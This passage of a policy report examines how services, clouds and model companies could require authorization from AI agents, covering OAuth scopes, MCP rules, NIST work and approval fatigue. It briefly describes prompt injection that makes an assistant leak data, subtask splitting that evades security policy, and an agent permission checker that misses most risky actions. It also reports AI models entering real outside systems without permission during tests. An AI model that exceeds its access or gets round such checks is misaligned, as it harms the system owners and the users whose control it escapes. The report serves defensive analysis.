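Card rules do not apply when an agent reads Dana's calendar or sends an email in her name. Those actions pass through other companies, some of which have made their customers adopt safer methods before. Google has restricted which apps may read Gmail since 2019, and GitHub, Amazon and Microsoft have required a second proof of identity at login. An agent that uses the official connection to Dana's calendar already needs her permission, but that permission is usually too broad to specify a particular task, and the agent can often avoid the official connection.

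### What each kind of provider can see and refuse

An API lets one program use another's data or functions. Three kinds of company could require authorization from agents, and each sees a different part of what an agent does.

| Provider | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Service whose API agents call, such as an online calendar | Each request and the account it concerns | A single action |
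| Cloud that hosts agents | Who rents the computers and where their traffic goes | A customer, or connections to certain addresses |
| Company that sells access to an AI model | The instructions it receives and the actions its model proposes | A response, or a customer's access to the model |

The service is in the best position to check a permission, because nothing happens unless it carries out the request. But it lacks information about why the agent requested the data and what the agent will do with it afterwards.

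A model company may see both Dana's $100 limit and her assistant's plan to buy a $600 seat, while the railway can't see both. But the model company sees only what the operator sends it, and the order is submitted by the operator's software rather than the model. A cloud provider usually knows the least about the task because the traffic is encrypted. Google and Microsoft are each a model company, an operator and a cloud provider.

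### Google's rules for apps that read Gmail

In May 2017 an attacker created an app called "Google Docs" and emailed people a link to Google's real permission screen, where many people let the app read their mail and contacts. Google stopped the attack within about an hour and said it had affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users, which could mean up to a million people. That July, Google began showing a warning before people connected to new apps it had not verified.

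A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that employees of some outside app developers had read users' emails. In October 2018 Google announced stricter rules, which took effect in January 2019. Only certain kinds of app, such as email programs and backup services, could read consumers' Gmail, and they could not use the contents for advertising. Developers had to apply for verification by mid-February. If they missed that deadline, Google planned to cut their apps off from existing users at the end of March.

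An app that sent Gmail data to its own servers also had to pass a yearly security assessment by an outside firm. Google expected this to cost between $15,000 and $75,000, or more. At $15,000, the assessment would cost 1.5 cents per user for an app with a million users and $15 per user for an app with 1,000. Google later moved to a tiered scheme that costs many small developers far less.

The rules broke some legitimate uses. In March 2019, IFTTT, a service that links people's online accounts, dropped its functions that read Gmail and kept those that only sent mail. Anyone who had used it to save receipts automatically had to find another way. It is harder to tell how much misuse the rules prevented, because Google can't see abuse on a developer's own servers.

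An AI assistant that reads Gmail through Google's API now has to go through the same process. The assessment covers how well the operator protects the data, but not whether the assistant follows Dana's instructions. Apps that keep the mail on the user's device are exempt from the assessment. Like the ruling on Perplexity's browser, this exemption gives operators a reason to run agents on their users' computers.

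### Compulsory multi-factor login

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. In May 2022 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, announced that everyone who contributed code would have to use multi-factor login by the end of 2023. About 16.5% of its active users already did. GitHub introduced the requirement group by group from March 2023 and gave each person 45 days to comply. It later reported that about 95% of the contributors it required to enroll that year had done so.

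This is strong evidence that the requirement changed behaviour, since the technology was old and most people had ignored it while it was optional. Complying took a developer only a free app and a few minutes, whereas leaving GitHub could mean abandoning a project. GitHub could also easily check whether each account had complied.

In May 2024, Amazon began requiring multi-factor login for the most powerful accounts on its cloud. It said more than 750,000 users of these accounts had turned it on between April and October. Microsoft began requiring it in October 2024 for the websites customers use to manage its Azure cloud. A year later, it began extending the rule to command-line tools and other programs that change a customer's systems, and it let customers ask for more time.

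Microsoft's second stage raised a problem similar to the one with agents. Many companies ran automatic scripts under an employee's username, and a script cannot answer a prompt on a phone. Microsoft told these companies to move the scripts to workload identities, which are accounts meant for software and exempt from the requirement. A rule about how people log in therefore pushed companies to stop running software under employees' accounts.

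The same rule would stop an assistant that has only Dana's password, but not one that works inside her browser after she has logged in, because that assistant uses the session she opened with her phone.

### Permission to read a calendar but not send email

OAuth, the usual standard for delegating access on the web, lets a user give one program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, describe an OAuth token as a record of consent, scope and duration. Suppose that Dana keeps her calendar and email with a company called mail.example, and wants her assistant to find a free Friday:

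1. **Request.** The assistant sends Dana's browser to mail.example and asks for one scope, or type of access, called calendar.read.
2. **Consent.** Dana logs in at mail.example, which shows her the assistant's name and the permission it wants. She approves. The assistant never sees her password.
3. **Token.** Her browser carries a one-time code back to the assistant, which exchanges it for an access token.
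4. **Use.** The assistant sends the token with each request. If it asks for Friday's events, mail.example supplies them. If it tries to send an email, mail.example finds no such scope and refuses.
5. **Expiry.** The token stops working after an hour. The assistant may also have a refresh token, with which it can get new access tokens without asking Dana.
6. **Revocation.** Dana can open her account settings at any time and disconnect the assistant.

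Some providers use a random string as the token and look up its meaning. Others sign a short record, which in this case could contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.mail.example",
  "sub": "dana-4821",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "aud": "https://calendar.mail.example",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp": 1796389200
}
```

The lines give the token's issuer, Dana's account, the assistant, the service that should accept the token, the permission, and the expiry time (1 p.m. UTC on 4 December 2026).

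The refusal in step 4 does not depend on the AI model's behaviour. If hidden text on a web page causes the assistant to try to email Dana's calendar to a stranger, mail.example still rejects the request. The assistant could still leak the calendar in another way, because the scope controls what the assistant may read but not what it does with the information.

Scopes are also broad. With calendar.read, the assistant can usually see a medical appointment next March as well as the free Friday. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program ask for more specific permission, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agents' identities. The railway could use it to describe one ticket to Boston for at most $100, much as a payment mandate does, but the railway and the assistant's operator would first have to agree on the format.

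The one-hour limit mainly reduces the harm from a stolen access token, because the refresh token can extend the permission for months. This kind of automatic renewal suits certificates but not agents. Revocation can also be slow. If a service checks only the signature and expiry time, an access token that Dana cancels at 12:05 may work until 1 p.m.

A service normally accepts a token from anyone who presents it, so a thief can use a stolen one. NIST recommends an existing extension called DPoP, which ties a token to a private key so that a thief can't use the token without the key.

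### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many services now let agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The service runs an MCP server that lists the data and functions it offers, and the agent connects as a client. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so the figure is better evidence of rapid growth than of the number of users.

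South notes that the first version of MCP had no authentication. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (28 July 2026), use OAuth but leave the most important choice to the people who build the connection.

| Matter | Status in the July 2026 rules |
|---|---|
| Having authorization at all | Optional |
| Following these rules, for web connections that have authorization | Recommended |
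| Sending a token with every request | Required under the rules |
| Rejecting tokens issued for a different server | Required under the rules |
| Asking only for the permissions a task needs | Recommended |
| Telling the client which permission is missing | Recommended |

The check in the fourth row prevents a dishonest calendar server from taking the token that Dana's assistant sent it and using it to open her files at another company.

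When an assistant needs more access, the server should name the missing permission so that the assistant can ask Dana for it. The assistant then requests the new permission together with all the earlier ones, to avoid losing them. This is convenient, but permissions tend to accumulate. An assistant that needed the calendar in January and email in March may still have access to both in June.

The preferred way for a client to identify itself is with a web address that leads to a file about the client, as in the token above. The client's identity depends on control of a domain, as it does with signed web requests. MCP earlier relied on a method that let any program register itself with a server. South criticised this method for creating large numbers of anonymous clients, and the July rules keep it only for older systems.

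Another change protects assistants that use several login services. An attacker who runs one service may trick the assistant into handing over a code issued by another. If a login response includes the issuer's name, the assistant must now check that it matches the one it expected. Login services don't have to include the name yet, but the rules include a notice that a future version will probably require it and that developers should prepare. Browser makers gave similar notice, though they could also penalise sites that ignored it.

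*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), an article for the foundation that looks after MCP, counts six changes to authorization in July and describes none of them as a new concept. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* considers all six worthwhile but finds that the protocol still doesn't cover agent identity, delegation, audit records or decisions about individual requests. Tigera sells security software and so benefits from pointing out gaps, but the rules support its finding. They require a server to check the token on every request but don't help it decide whether Dana wanted that particular request.

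Another gap involves agents that use tools on the same computer. For the usual type of local connection, under the rules, developers should take credentials from the computer's settings instead of using this OAuth process. NIST warns that such credentials are often stored unprotected in files and logs.

MCP has no one to enforce authorization across its servers. The companies behind the most popular assistants could do this by warning users about servers that lack it, or by refusing to connect to them. They would have to exempt servers that offer only public information, such as weather forecasts, because a login would add nothing there.

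### What clouds add

Large cloud providers now sell tools that give each agent its own identity. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lists agents in a company's directory, much like employees, so that an administrator can see which agents exist, restrict what they can access and switch one off. Amazon's AgentCore Identity also stores the tokens that an agent uses with outside services, so developers don't have to write them into the agent's code. Such products could replace the shared keys that many organisations still use for their agents.

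Companies can also approve connections centrally. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's blog, an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization lets an organisation decide which MCP servers its staff can use, and employees find them connected when they first log in, without having to approve each one. This works as long as the administrator chooses the servers carefully.

Nvidia, which makes the chips that run many AI models, also offers controls for agents. Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, reports that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform limits what agents can do as they run and offers optional hardware monitoring. This could help a company control the agents it runs on its own machines.

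All these tools serve the organisation that owns the agent. A bank can require them for its own agents, but a railway has no reason to recognise an entry in the bank's directory. Consumers such as Dana don't even have a directory or an administrator. NIST describes the consumer case as harder, because a business has little control over its customers' agents. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is exploring credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

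### When agents pass authority to other agents

Suppose Dana's assistant asks a specialised travel agent to find her ticket, and the travel agent asks a third program to pay. The railway then receives a request from a program Dana has never heard of. OAuth's designers planned for a user and an app, not a chain of agents. Ibrahim and Li explain that each further step would need another token nested inside the last, and that nobody can change the tokens' contents once the work has begun.

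Tallam (2026), who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, argues in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that this problem would remain even if nobody could trick an agent with hidden instructions. Tallam divides the problem into three parts: how authority passes down the chain, what agents can learn by combining data, and how long a permission stays valid.

Passing authority from one agent to the next is the easiest part to solve. Each agent should receive no more power than the one before it, and cryptography can guarantee this. Some tokens let their holder add a restriction but never remove one, so the travel agent could narrow "one ticket for at most $100" to "pay this railway $94" but could not raise the limit. Tallam cites a design that checks such a token in 0.049 milliseconds and rejected all 600 attacks in its tests. The checks are fast enough, but every company in the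 chain has to accept the same kind of token and interpret its limits the same way, and no rule or dominant company makes them do so.

Cryptography also cannot verify that the original permission was right. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that some designs rely on an AI model to choose its scope. If the model interprets Dana's request too broadly, every step in the chain can stay within a permission she did not mean to give.

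Combining data is harder to control. One agent may have permission to read a company's anonymous complaints and another to read its holiday calendar. A third that receives both results might work out who complained, even though neither of the first two broke a rule. A service that handles only one of the requests cannot detect this. In a study that Tallam cites, an attack split legitimate requests into subtasks that were each harmless but together violated security policy, and it succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

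The third difficulty is that services may keep accepting a token until it expires, even after Dana cancels the permission. If the token has T seconds left and the agent takes v actions a second, up to v × T unauthorized actions can follow. At ten actions a second, a token with an hour left allows 36,000. If the token is instead limited to 50 uses, at most 50 actions can follow the cancellation, however fast the agent works. But the agent then has to return to the issuer after every 50 actions, so the issuer has more requests to handle and a failure there stops the agent.

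It is also unclear what cancelling should do when several people share an agent. If Dana and a colleague both use the travel agent, her cancellation should not cut off the colleague. One proposal in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* is to keep a map of who has delegated what to whom, and to let a shared agent continue while at least one valid path leads to it. Somebody has to maintain that map across all the companies involved, which is much harder than maintaining it within a single company.

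Tallam compares authorization with web encryption, which sites once used only for sensitive pages and later turned on everywhere because deciding case by case took more work than encrypting everything. The comparison works for checking authorization, but less well for the rules being checked, because encryption is the same for every page, whereas somebody has to decide what each agent may do.

### NIST's unfinished work

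NIST could help companies agree on common methods. On 5 February 2026 it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues that proposed a project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. Comments were due by 2 April. The paper also covers how to log an agent's actions and trace them to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

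The project is meant to produce working examples built from commercial products and a practical guide, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. It concentrates on agents inside organisations and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not cover Dana's assistant visiting the railway's website. The software company WorkOS says NIST treats chains of several agents as an open question.

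Progress since then has been modest. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, but the project was still "planned" according to the programme for a conference talk on 10 November, Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST published its blog post on common mistakes in August and a second post in the series on 27 October, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

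On 15 September NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). Agents use the same kinds of token as other software, so clouds that follow the advice will make agents' credentials safer too.

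The responses to NIST show why stricter rules may meet resistance. OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* warns that without a shared way to verify credentials, systems fall back on allowing everything. But it asks for guidance rather than detailed mandates, because teams cut corners when requirements become too burdensome. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) says compliance costs also affect competition because they weigh more on smaller firms. Google's early price for Gmail assessments is an example.

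NIST's guidelines do not bind private companies, but government agencies or large cloud providers could require compliance through contracts, much as card networks spread their security standard through contracts with merchants.

### Prompts that people approve without reading

OAuth depends on Dana reading the permission screen. In 2017, a fake Google Docs app fooled people at this step by using a misleading name on a genuine permission screen. Agents will make such mistakes more likely if they ask for permission more often. At 15 seconds each, 20 requests a day would take Dana five minutes and 200 would take 50 minutes, though she would probably stop reading them long before that.

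Attackers already exploit this habit. NIST describes how criminals with a stolen password send repeated login requests to the owner's phone until the owner approves one. It expects users to form the same habit if agents ask for approval too often. Approval then gives a false sense of control, because the record shows that Dana agreed even though she never considered the question.

MCP also creates a risk by letting a server ask the user for information through the agent. The protocol includes a warning to developers not to request passwords or other sensitive data this way, but a dishonest server operator can ignore it, and users accustomed to answering the agent's questions may provide the data.

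One remedy is to ask the user for approval less often, with each request covering more. Some AI companies are working on plans that the user approves once, before the agent starts. Dana could agree to a search of three railways and one purchase for at most $100, and the assistant would ask her again only if it needed something else. This depends on software that can reliably recognise when the agent departs from the plan.

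Software that decides when an agent needs a person's approval can miss actions that require it. Tallam cites an evaluation in which the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, missed 81% of the actions it should have caught. The researchers had made the test scenarios deliberately ambiguous. The failure rate should be lower for ordinary requests, which are clearer, but a person's judgement is most useful when a request is unclear.

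### Which providers could insist

A provider's power over an operator depends on whether the operator can get the same thing elsewhere. In the adopter's condition, the penalty P can't exceed the cost of switching. Suppose recording and proving each user's permission would cost an operator $50,000 a year. If a model company required this and switching to a rival cost $20,000, the operator would switch. But if mail.example required it, the operator would comply, because no other company can supply Dana's existing email and refusing would lose the operator $300,000 in sales to customers who keep their mail there.

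Services that hold people's data therefore have the most power to require authorization. They have reason to use it, since their own users suffer when an agent misbehaves. Google and Microsoft have another reason, because both offer assistants that compete with the ones they would be checking. An expensive assessment for outside developers could both protect users and hurt rivals, as Apple's tracking prompt did.

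These providers can enforce authorization only when agents use their APIs. South observes that agents operating a browser bypass API permissions entirely. If mail.example made its official connection expensive or slow, operators could have their agents open the website in Dana's browser instead, with access to everything in her account. The result would be worse than with the calendar token. NIST concludes that the secure path must also be easy for consumers.

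Detection tools are a poor substitute for an official path for agents. Two industry coalitions say these tools block automation without checking whether a user has delegated authority (Kotz, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*).

Clouds have less control over agents, because an operator can move its agent to another cloud or to its own computers. A cloud also cannot easily tell an agent from any other program unless the customer uses its agent products. It can require agents to have identities within those products, and Amazon's remote browser already signs its requests. Clouds have some reason to go further, since websites may block a whole range of a cloud's addresses if its customers cause trouble. But websites would get most of the benefit, while the cloud would risk losing the customers it inconvenienced.

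Model companies could reach many agents at once, because relatively few companies sell the strongest models. They can also check who their customers are. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its advanced models through its API. This ID check identifies OpenAI's customer but doesn't show whether Dana has approved a purchase.

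A model company that went further alone would lose customers to its rivals. If the leading companies acted together, operators could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No model company or cloud can cut off an operator that runs such a model on its own computers. The strongest closed models are better at difficult work, but a task like buying a train ticket doesn't require the best model. Self-hosting costs money and takes skill, so most small operators will probably not bother unless a requirement is very burdensome, but operators with something to hide would be among the most willing to do it.

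A self-hosted agent still has to call the same services as any other agent. To access Dana's calendar through the official API, it needs her token, whichever model it uses and wherever it runs. A check at the service therefore covers agents that the cloud and the model company cannot control, as long as those agents use the official API.

### Agents that get in without permission

A rule about which credentials an agent must present does not stop an agent that gets in without them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes tests, disclosed in 2026, in which the company's models entered real outside systems without permission. The models had been given cybersecurity tasks and told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

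NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a flaw, or find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. Short-lived tokens leave fewer credentials to find, and fixing flaws promptly leaves fewer to exploit, but both measures depend on the owner of the system under attack.

The operator and its cloud provider can act earlier by limiting where the agent can connect. Anthropic's models would not have reached other people's machines if their test environment could connect only to the machines built for the test. Dana's assistant is harder to confine this way because it needs the open web to compare fares.
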